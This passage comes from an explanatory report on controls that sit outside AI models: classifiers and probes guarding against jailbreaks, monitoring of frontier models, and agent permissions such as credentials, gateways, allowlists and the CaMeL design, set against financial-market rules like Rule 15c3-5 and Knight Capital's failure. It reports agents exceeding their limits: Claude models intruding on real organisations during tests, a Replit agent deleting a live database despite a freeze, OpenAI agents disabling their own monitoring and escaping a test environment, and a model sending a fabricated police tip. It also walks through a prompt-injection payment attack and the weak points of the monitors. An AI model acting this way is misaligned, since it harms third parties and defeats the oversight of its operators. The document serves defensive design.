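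### Judging the question and the answer together

Some replies look harmless unless they are read with the question. The 2025 output classifier had no access to the question, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then repeatedly checks the reply alongside it as the reply grows. This halved the rate of serious breaches but needed 50% more computing, because the exchange classifier used a larger model to check replies.

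To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper classifier in front. It screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges on to the expensive one, which makes the decision. The cheap classifier can afford many false alarms, since a false alarm leads to a closer look and not to a refusal. If screening costs c₁ per exchange, the closer look costs c₂, and a share e of exchanges gets one, the average cost is

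c₁ + e·c₂.

The screening model was about a third the size of the other model and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total compute was 0.33c₂ + 0.10c₂ = 0.43c₂. Screening used about 77% of this, so a screening step that needed almost no compute would remove most of the total. The final system therefore screens with a probe, a small detector that uses the main model's internal calculations. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the total to about 0.055c₂, an eighth of what it was.

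Cunningham and colleagues tested each design by paying people to attack it. They counted a serious breach when a single attack method produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious breaches found | Attackers' queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
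| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper main model, because the cost of the external classifier doesn't depend on the main model.

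The savings are well established, but the gain in robustness is less certain. The final system had one serious breach in 198,000 queries. About 1.7 would be expected at the preceding design's rate, so this result is no evidence of improvement. The three newer designs together had 8 breaches in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older design's rate. This is more convincing, but the main models differed, and Cunningham and colleagues changed half of the questions and raised the rewards over the course of testing.

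The refusal rates also need careful interpretation. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 study, but their own rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Both intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final system.

A rate of 0.05% is low, but dangerous requests are presumably even rarer. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get weapons information and a system flagged 50 in 100,000, at least 49 of those 50 flags would be wrong. This is one reason developers put so much work into harmless examples.

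### Detectors inside the guarded model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has worked out so far. The model normally uses these numbers once and discards them. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If ψ_t stands for the activations at token t, the score is

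z_t = W·ψ_t + b,

where the weights W and the constant b come from training. This takes very little computing. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters.

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe scores every token. If two replies open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position t in proportion to exp(z̄_t), where z̄_t is the average. Positions with low scores then hardly count, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless. A high score in a harmless reply counts heavily, which is appropriate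 because a single false alarm can end the reply.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe beat the small screening classifier and nearly matched the larger one, though it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two external classifiers. The probe's scores were also less closely correlated with the larger classifier's than the small classifier's were. This fits Littlewood and Miller's argument for deliberate diversity, since adding a detector that used a different kind of evidence helped more than adding a second model that read the same text, even though all three detectors learned from the same examples.

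By the measures in the first section, however, the probe is much less independent of the main model than an external classifier is. It runs on the same processors and uses only what the main model has computed. If the main model fails to recognise a disguised request as dangerous, its activations may contain no sign of danger either. Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its answers. The tests give some support for this when the attackers are people, but they did not cover a model that was itself trying to avoid detection.

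The probe also depends on the exact version of the main model. Retraining the model changes what its activations represent, so the probe's old weights may be useless. Cunningham and colleagues did their research on Claude Sonnet 4, but the probe in the final system uses the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. An external classifier reads text, so it can stay in place when the company replaces the main model, although the share of attacks it catches may change, as it did for the monitor in the driving simulator. Refitting a probe is at least easy, since a quarter of the training data was enough.

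The order of the two steps makes this dependence more serious. The external classifier examines only what the probe passes on, so an attack that the probe misses never reaches the more independent check. If the probe stopped working after an update, both checks would fail. The developer could guard against this by also sending a random 1% of all exchanges to the external classifier. By the formula above, this would raise the compute required from 0.055c₂ to about 0.065c₂. It would not stop many attacks, but it would show when the probe had begun to miss them.

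Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future work could integrate the classifier more closely with the main model, for example by using the classifier's signals while the main model generates text. This might make the system more robust against users, but it would also give the main model and its monitor more in common.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own models

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its models during training and testing. Classifiers check a model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing. The investigators examine what the model did with its tools, any reasoning it wrote down and the sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat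 safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. Pausing is a sensible default when people are unsure, but nearly an hour may pass before anyone stops a model that can act in seconds. Anthropic's output classifier, by contrast, can stop a reply mid-sentence. For fast actions, OpenAI's system is closer to a monitor without an enforcement point, so other barriers have to contain the model until people respond.

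OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models, though this varies widely between tasks. Anthropic's figure of 1% is not directly comparable because its classifiers look for one kind of content in conversations, while OpenAI's investigators must determine whether a long series of actions broke a rule. The difference does suggest that screening takes little computing and that most of the computing goes to understanding what the screening finds.

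The investigators' evidence may also be getting worse. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that monitoring its newest model's written reasoning had become less reliable.

### Judging meaning and being simple enough to verify

A classifier has to distinguish a chemistry lesson from instructions for a weapon, in any language and however the user phrases the request. It can't do this by comparing a measurement with a fixed limit, as a shutdown system does with pressure, so it needs much of the main model's ability. An engineer can check every part of the shutdown system's comparison, but the classifier, like any language model used as a monitor, is too complex for the complete analysis that Anderson required.

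Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless questions from a standard chemistry exam, but 26% of harmless questions at the level of a research student. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes and caught more attacks. The monitor therefore improves by becoming more like the component it checks, which also makes it harder to verify. A probe has the same problem, even though it is only a weighted sum, because it relies on the main model to interpret the text. Nobody can verify the probe's judgement without verifying the main model too.

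Developers can make classification easier by narrowing what the classifier must detect. A classifier for one class of weapons needs to learn only one boundary, and developers can supply many examples on both sides of it. Narrowing also limits false refusals to a small group of users. It does not make the classifier verifiable, though, and it leaves everything outside the chosen field to the model's trained refusals.

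Combining different kinds of classifiers also helps, as the pairing of a probe with an external classifier showed. That benefit was measured on attacks devised against earlier systems, and it may shrink once attackers look for prompts that defeat both classifiers.

Developers have to rely on testing, which must continue for as long as the system is in use. Classifiers are easy to update, since developers can add a new topic to the written rules, generate examples and train again. But test results depend heavily on who runs the tests. In the paid programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the design with two external classifiers, but experts outside the programme found some, with considerable effort and automated tools. The lack of a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a proof.

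One part of these systems is simple enough to verify: the rule that nothing more reaches the user once the classifier has flagged a reply. During the prototype's trial, an attacker appeared to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had worked correctly and a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the flag. Cunningham and colleagues later found other infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks. Developers can look for these ordinary software faults with the methods engineers use for a shutdown valve. For an agent that acts through tools, more of the constraint can be this simple, because a permission system can refuse a command without judging what it means.

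## AI agents: permissions enforced outside the model

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests that were meant to involve only fictional companies in a closed simulation. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the prompt told the models they had no internet access. The test machines did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments, and neither company had noticed.

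Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were not supposed to attack anything outside the exercise, but this constraint existed only as a sentence in the prompt that wrongly described them as offline. The prompt did not forbid attacks on outside systems or limit where the models could search. The sentence may have been worse than none, because a model that believes it is offline has reason to treat every system it can reach as part of the exercise.

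Without a barrier on the network, the outcome depended on whether each model recognised that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four of its runs, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself again that everything was simulated. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against reading much into so few runs, but they do show that a constraint inside a model can fail because the model is wrong about where it is.

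The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do unaided. Containment was therefore the main safeguard, and nobody had checked it properly. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only when it reviewed its records in late July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then had not detected the intrusions.

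The incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 runs in the review. A person reading 5,000 of those transcripts at random would have had only about a one in five chance of finding any of the six, but trying to open an outside website from the affected test machines would have revealed the fault immediately. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to the same underlying issue, which makes them a common-cause failure.

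Anthropic suggests that a prompt clearly stating which systems were off limits would probably have kept the models off the internet. Such a prompt would be easy to add as a second safeguard, but it would still depend on the model following it. Anthropic also lists checking every route to the internet before a test begins, which would not depend on the model.

### Replit's deleted database

A simpler case occurred a year earlier, in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data.

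Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said this should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a program would use a copy. It also promised a mode that would let the agent discuss plans without changing any code.

Separate databases are ordinary practice in software development and cost little. They do not remove the danger completely, because new code eventually has to reach the live system. If the agent can release its own changes, it can release one that deletes the live data, so someone other than the agent has to control releases.

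### Following one payment

In May 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners advised organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. But an agent needs some access to be useful. Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay a printing firm's invoice for £1,840, which arrived by email. In an attack called prompt injection, someone has planted a sentence in the email telling any AI that reads it to send the money to the attacker's account instead. The agent obeys and requests the payment to that account.

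The agent does not have the company's bank password. For each task, a separate server issues a credential, a piece of data that proves what its holder may do. This one permits a single payment of up to £2,000 from one account and expires after ten minutes. If a credential permits n payments of at most L each, a thief or a misled agent can lose the company no more than

n × L.

Here the credential puts £2,000 at risk, whereas one for twenty such payments would put £40,000 at risk. Its short lifetime helps because people react slowly. At OpenAI, nearly an hour may pass between a monitor flagging a problem and a person stopping the model, and by then this credential would have expired. But the server must not renew it whenever the agent requests it.

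The credential limits the loss but does not prevent the theft, since £1,840 is within the limit. The agent's request next goes to a gateway, a program on another machine that holds the real key to the bank account. The gateway reads the payee, account number, amount and invoice number, and ignores any explanation from the agent. It compares the account number with the company's register of suppliers, finds that it is not the printer's, and refuses the payment. It also checks whether the company has already paid the invoice, and keeps a running total of the day's payments so that an agent cannot get around the limit by dividing one large payment into several small ones.

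Like a reference monitor, the gateway works only if every request has to pass through it. A network allowlist ensures this by listing the addresses that the agent's machine may contact, and equipment outside the machine blocks everything else. Here the list contains the gateway and the company's mail server. If the agent finds an old bank password in an email, it cannot use the password because it cannot reach the bank's website. An allowlist that contained only the test network would have prevented the Anthropic incidents, regardless of the prompt.

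The gateway's refusal is sometimes a false intervention, since the printer may really have changed banks. The gateway therefore passes a mismatch to a finance employee, who calls the printer on a number from the register. The approval applies only to the exact request the employee saw, so the agent cannot change the amount afterwards. Approvers, like safety drivers, lose attention when nothing goes wrong. If the company makes 400 payments a day and someone has to approve each one, they will probably stop reading them. If only new or changed accounts need approval, there may be five requests a day, and the approver has time to make the calls.

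Finally, the bank keeps its own record of payments, so the company can check if the agent reports that it has paid the printer. An executive at the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, recommends treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim and the receiving system's log as the evidence. The company also has to keep such logs long enough to investigate problems it discovers late. He cites a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which went undetected for 72 days. By then, an organisation that deleted its logs after a month would have had none left from when the tip was sent.

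Each of these checks has some remaining connection to the agent that could defeat it:

| Check | What could defeat it |
|---|---|
| Short-lived credential | The agent finds a permanent one in a file or an email |
| Gateway | The agent can edit the supplier register |
| Network allowlist | A permitted service forwards traffic to other addresses |
| Approval by an employee | The employee relies on a summary that the agent wrote |
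| The bank's log | The agent is also the one that compares the records |

Credentials can also be used to stop an agent. Participants in a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) pointed out that isolating one computer may not be enough, because an agent can act through several connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they wanted more work on containing agents by cancelling their credentials and limiting their authorisations. In the payment example, cancelling the credential would stop the payment even if another copy of the agent were running elsewhere, as long as the gateway checks for cancellations each time.

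### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

The gateway caught the fraud because the company had a register to compare the request with. It had no information about whether the account number came from the employee or from the email. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps track of this. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts:

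- A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does not read emails, web pages or other untrusted material.
- A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it, such as a name or an amount. It has no tools.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It attaches a tag to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it applies the policies, which are small functions that allow or deny the call.

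Simon Willison proposed the division between two models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues added the tags and policies because the division alone does not protect the data that the program handles.

For the printer's invoice, the planning model might write a program like this:

```
email   = find_email("printer's invoice")
account = ask_quarantined_model("account number?", email)
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("amount due?", email)
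send_money(account, amount)
```

Only the quarantined model reads the planted sentence. The sentence cannot make the agent send a second payment or forward the employee's other emails, because the program contains no such steps. But it can cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number, and the program, running exactly as written, will then pay the attacker.

The tags are there to prevent this. Nikolaou and colleagues give a suitable rule, in which "tainted" means that a value derives from an untrusted source:

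send_money is allowed only if neither the recipient nor the amount is tainted.

A value calculated from others inherits the least trusted of their tags. In the version that Nikolaou and colleagues use, the order runs from trusted values, through the user's own input and untrusted tool results, to the output of the quarantined model. If z is calculated from x and y, then

tag(z) = max(tag(x), tag(y)),

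where a higher tag means less trust. Adding a trusted delivery charge to an amount from the email, for example, does not make the total trustworthy.

Under this rule, the interpreter blocks the payment to the attacker. It would also block an honest payment, because the printer's real account number came from the same email. To pay the invoice, the program would have to take the account number from the supplier register and ask the employee to confirm the amount. Strict policies stop attacks but also reduce the agent's autonomy.

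### CaMeL's guarantee and its price

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can take only the steps in a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may influence which branch of the plan runs, but cannot add a branch. The guarantee holds however persuasive the planted text is, because no model has to recognise it as an attack.

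The two models can be identical. Peters-Gill and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for both roles in their main demonstration. Shared errors matter less here than when one model checks another's work, because CaMeL's protection comes from limits on what each copy can read and do. The interpreter enforces those limits without relying on either copy's judgement.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as handling email, banking and travel bookings, in which attackers have planted instructions in the data. Their agent solved 77% of the tasks with CaMeL's guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. That overhead is far larger than the roughly 1% that Anthropic estimates for its latest classifiers. But CaMeL rules out one kind of failure if its assumptions hold, whereas those classifiers catch most attacks of one kind.

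CaMeL assumes that the user's request is safe. If the employee copies the planted sentence from the email into the request, the planning model will treat it as an instruction. CaMeL also depends on the planning model to write a reasonable program. If that model chose a harmful step by itself, only the policies on tool calls could stop it, and they cover only what somebody thought to write down. CaMeL therefore protects much better against outsiders who plant instructions than against a model that works against its user.

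*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a computer, points out that the quarantined model must also not control any part of the plan. This condition is easy to break. Suppose the program pays supplier A if an email confirms a delivery, and supplier B otherwise. Both account numbers come from the register and have trusted tags, yet whoever wrote the email decides which supplier gets the money. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) treats this problem formally and concludes that tags that follow data but not decisions are not enough for some plans. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this gap by also tagging values affected by a decision.

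The tags can also miss information that a program reveals by not doing something. In an example from *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the program skips a branch, so CaMeL never applies the tag that the branch would have triggered. *The LLMbda Calculus* also notes that CaMeL lacks a soundness proof comparable to the paper's own, and that Debenedetti and colleagues called formalisation a crucial direction for further work. CaMeL's interpreter is still a far better candidate for such a proof than a language model, because it is conventional software with explicit rules.

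### Checking the whole plan, and agents that call agents

CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies only when the program reaches that call. This makes some rules awkward to express, such as a rule that every open security ticket must eventually be closed. The agent may also spend an hour on a plan that lacks a required approval before the interpreter blocks the last step.

Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the plan before any of it runs. Software converts the program into a diagram of all the states it could pass through, and a model checker, a tool that searches such diagrams exhaustively, looks for a path that breaks a rule. For payments, the company could require that on every path

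no payment happens until approval has happened.

If the checker finds a path that violates the rule, the planning model receives a description of the path and tries to repair the plan. The check uses no language model and makes no tool calls. To be cautious, it assumes that a loop can repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also cannot evaluate facts that become known only during the task, such as the actual account number, so CaMeL's ordinary checks still have to cover those.

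Peters-Gill and colleagues examined a different gap, which appears when one agent gives work to another. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without additional policies, and planted an instruction in its database of job applicants. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about the applicants, then told a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating and database agents did not obey the planted instruction because they treated the database contents as untrusted. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. The notification agent then wrote a plan that also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

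The system failed even though each agent kept its own guarantee, because the tags were lost at the boundary between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that, under a mild assumption about what users can request, this weakness affects every system in which agents call one another and at least one tool returns untrusted data.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels for communicating with each other, one for trusted instructions in ordinary language and one for untrusted values, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot read. On a benchmark adapted from AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two rates are too close to indicate much about how often the boundary problem would occur in practice. The demonstration with the job applicants is better evidence, because it shows that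 the attack works and why. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

### Who can change the settings

All these mechanisms have settings, such as the supplier register, the allowlist and the policies. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened monitoring in software they were editing. An agent that can edit a monitor's settings has authority over the monitor, even if the monitor runs on a separate machine and uses a different model.

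A company can keep those settings in an account that the agent cannot write to, and require a person to approve any change. This is harder for coding agents than for the payment agent, because editing software is their job and a program's monitoring is often part of its code. The company can at least have the monitor send a regular signal, such as once a minute, and have a separate system pause the agent if the signals stop, without waiting to find out why. A broken monitor will then interrupt legitimate work, so the monitor has to be reliable too.

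In July 2026, agents escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI. The following month, OpenAI announced stricter requirements for its research environments. It now designs network controls so that compromising one workload, or one of the services that support it, does not by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege to a network. OpenAI also reduced what the barriers have in common by removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that remain in force when nobody is using them.

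The requirement is a design aim, and the announcement does not give test results for it. OpenAI reports that it has caused great cost and delays to its research. Many workloads involving Astra, its newest model at the time, were still on hold in August because they had not met the new standard.

### The practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices use the term "super intelligence" because US agencies are to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order.

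According to a summary in the National Law Review, the agencies want operators to design controls assuming that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Anthropic and Irregular had implicitly assumed the opposite. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists the main technical controls: access only to what the task requires, a strict network allowlist, and a monitored gateway for any connection the agent needs. Where possible, operators should also use each machine only once, so that nothing an agent leaves behind can affect the next run.

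Several of the practices concern the monitors themselves:

- Agents must not be able to reach the monitors or their logs.
- Operators should attack their own monitors to look for weaknesses, and treat the text that a monitor reads as a possible attack on it.
- They should place "canaries" in the environment, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its limits.
- They should have a policy for shutting agents down when a monitor fails or something tampers with it.
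- When they use a model to check facts after an incident, it should come from a different model family. The evidence that related models share errors supports this.

Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should confirm that the monitors, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work. They can, for example, replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it. The same checks make sense before a first run, because the open connection in Anthropic's tests existed before anything went wrong.

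The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the operator's controls. They consider an agent instructed if it follows a planted sentence, so the fraudulent payment would not be a control incident. The distinction is useful for investigators, who need to know whether the agent or an attacker caused the problem. It matters less for designing the controls, because the gateway should refuse the payment in either case.

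In his TechRadar article, the Mitiga executive criticises this definition and the focus on AI developers. By his account, about half of the incidents that developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. He also objects that the practices call for monitoring the model, its software, the host computer and the network, but not the identities and credentials through which an agent acts. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in the subject, but the gap matters because, in the payment example, the use of a credential at the bank would be among the clearest signs of trouble. The practices do call for operators to revoke any credentials that an agent has accessed during an incident.

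The practices are voluntary for developers, but the lawyers' summary in the National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company has acted reasonably.

### Harm through permitted actions

A permission system checks actions against rules, but some harmful actions satisfy every rule. Suppose a registered supplier sends an invoice for paper that nobody ordered. The account number matches the register, the amount is below the limit and the bank's log is accurate. The gateway will approve the payment unless its rules also require a matching order. If the agent also places orders, there will be a matching order, and the company may buy a large amount of paper it does not need.

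CaMeL has a similar limit. An employee might ask an agent to summarise an audit report and send the summary to the board. If someone has planted text in the report that makes the quarantined model leave out the worst finding, the plan still runs as intended, but the board receives a misleading summary. A policy could forbid sending anything derived from an untrusted document, but then the agent could not do the task.

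MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate parts of its incident guidance for cybersecurity incidents and for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, because a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions.

Operators can limit the damage from permitted actions without judging each one, for example by capping the number of orders per day or holding changes for an hour so that someone can cancel them. These measures work best when the harm comes from many small actions or is easy to undo. They do little about a single misleading summary of a report that a board acts on the same afternoon. Preventing that depends on how accurately the model summarizes the report and whether anyone on the board reads the original.

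## Laws on who controls the limits: machinery and market access

The company in the payment example could decide who edited the supplier register and who set the payment limits, but the law restricts that choice in stock trading and machine building. American stockbrokers must control the limits on automated trading themselves rather than leave them to the customers whose orders they check. From January 2027, EU law will forbid self-learning machines from changing their own safety limits in ways that could be dangerous. A bill in the US Congress would let the government order an AI company to switch off its models.

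These laws mostly govern who may set, change or use a limit, but having that authority does not ensure that the limit works. In 2012, the broker Knight Capital had full control over its limits, but none of them could stop the orders that lost it more than $460 million.

### Why brokers may not leave the limits to their customers

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for its customers and for itself. Some broker-dealers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier. With "naked" access, nobody checked these orders before they reached the exchange, and some brokers relied on the customer's assurance that it had its own controls.

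The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, which it explains in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The broker is legally responsible for everything traded under its identifier, and a customer who controlled the limits would in effect be "policing itself". The SEC was also concerned about speed. A faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, places orders worth

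1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

in the two minutes it might take someone to notice. If the broker's system checked every order against a total limit of $10 million, it would stop the same program in less than two seconds.

Under the rule's text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), the broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total of credit or capital,
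- orders whose price or size is outside set bounds, or that appear to be duplicates,
- orders that break a regulation that applies before entry, such as a trading halt, and
- orders for securities that the customer or broker may not trade.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Only the broker's staff may, for example, raise a customer's credit limit during the day. The broker can buy the software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer. SEC staff judge independence by the substance of the relationship, so a supplier that shares no ownership with the customer is still not independent if their business relationship could interfere with the controls, according to *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014).

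A hedge fund may still check its own orders, but its software cannot be the only check. The fund could loosen the limit whenever it wanted to take more risk, and a single mistake in its systems could both create a bad order and approve it.

The rule has some exceptions. A broker may hand over certain regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. This requires a written contract and a thorough review, and the first broker remains responsible. Brokers that only route orders between exchanges, as other regulations require, need only the check for erroneous orders. Manual checks are enough for orders that people handle entirely by hand.

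A firm can also have exclusive control formally but not in practice. In 2021, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, found that some firms relied on suppliers' tools without understanding them, or let a trading venue set their limits (*Market Access*).

The rule separates the broker from its customer, but when a broker trades for itself or sends orders through its own software, the same firm runs both the constrained component and the limits.

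### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. One of its systems, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter made Power Peg stop sending child orders once the exchanges had filled the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

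In July 2012, Knight replaced Power Peg with new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. A technician did not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the programme opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it had no working counter.

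SMARS turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. Its engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began to run Power Peg too.

Knight had several controls that might have helped:

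| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks in the systems that passed orders to SMARS | The parent orders were fine; SMARS created the bad ones afterwards |
| A price cap 9.5% away from the best market price | It did not cover orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, which included the 212 |
| A $2 million limit on the account that collected unmatched trades | Nothing linked the limit to order entry |
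| PMON, a display of the firm's positions | It showed trades only after they had happened, gave no alerts, did not display the limits and ran late in heavy trading |
| 97 automatic emails before the opening, with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. But PMON, the monitoring system, could not enforce limits, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

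The unwanted positions totalled $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate the account passed its $2 million limit in less than a second. An automatic stop set that low might have halted trading needlessly many times, but Knight could have afforded a much higher one. A stop at $100 million would have ended trading after about 40 seconds. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been roughly $7 million.

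A check on what left SMARS would have been more precise. For a parent order of Q shares, the child orders must satisfy

q₁ + q₂ + … ≤ Q,

where each q is the number of shares in one completed child order. Another part of Knight's system already had the information that the parent orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to SMARS. The original counter had enforced the same limit from inside the component, and it disappeared when someone reorganised the code. A separate program between SMARS and the exchanges would not have depended on what Knight's engineers did to Power Peg.

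Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). Its trading loss was nearly 40 times as large, so a broker already had a strong financial reason to install such a control. Neither that reason nor the legal duty had been enough. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls when the rule took effect and concluded that they satisfied it. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. After an earlier error cost $7.5 million in October 2011, Knight had fixed the system involved without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

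### Trading by AI agents

US regulators have not written separate limits for AI trading. The SEC's staff already apply Rule 15c3-5 to every order, whether a person enters it or a computer generates it, so an order from a language model has to pass the same checks as any other. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that AI agents may exceed their authority or take steps that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider guardrails on what agents can do, but doesn't add to their existing duties. FINRA's chief information officer says in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI".

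This neutral approach suits a limit on orders, because the limit works without information about how the trader reached its decision. The rule protects the broker and the market against large errors, but it does little for a customer whose agent loses $5,000 on permitted trades.

That gap matters more now that ordinary investors can use trading agents. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* compared the terms of five platforms that introduced such agents in 2026 and found that all five leave the risk of bad decisions with the customer. Robinhood does not supervise the agents that customers connect, but keeps each agent's money in a separate account. Coinbase lets the customer cap the size of trades. Such caps are independent of the agent as long as the agent cannot log in as the customer. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have asked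 the SEC for its view of agentic trading, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

### Machines that learn under EU law

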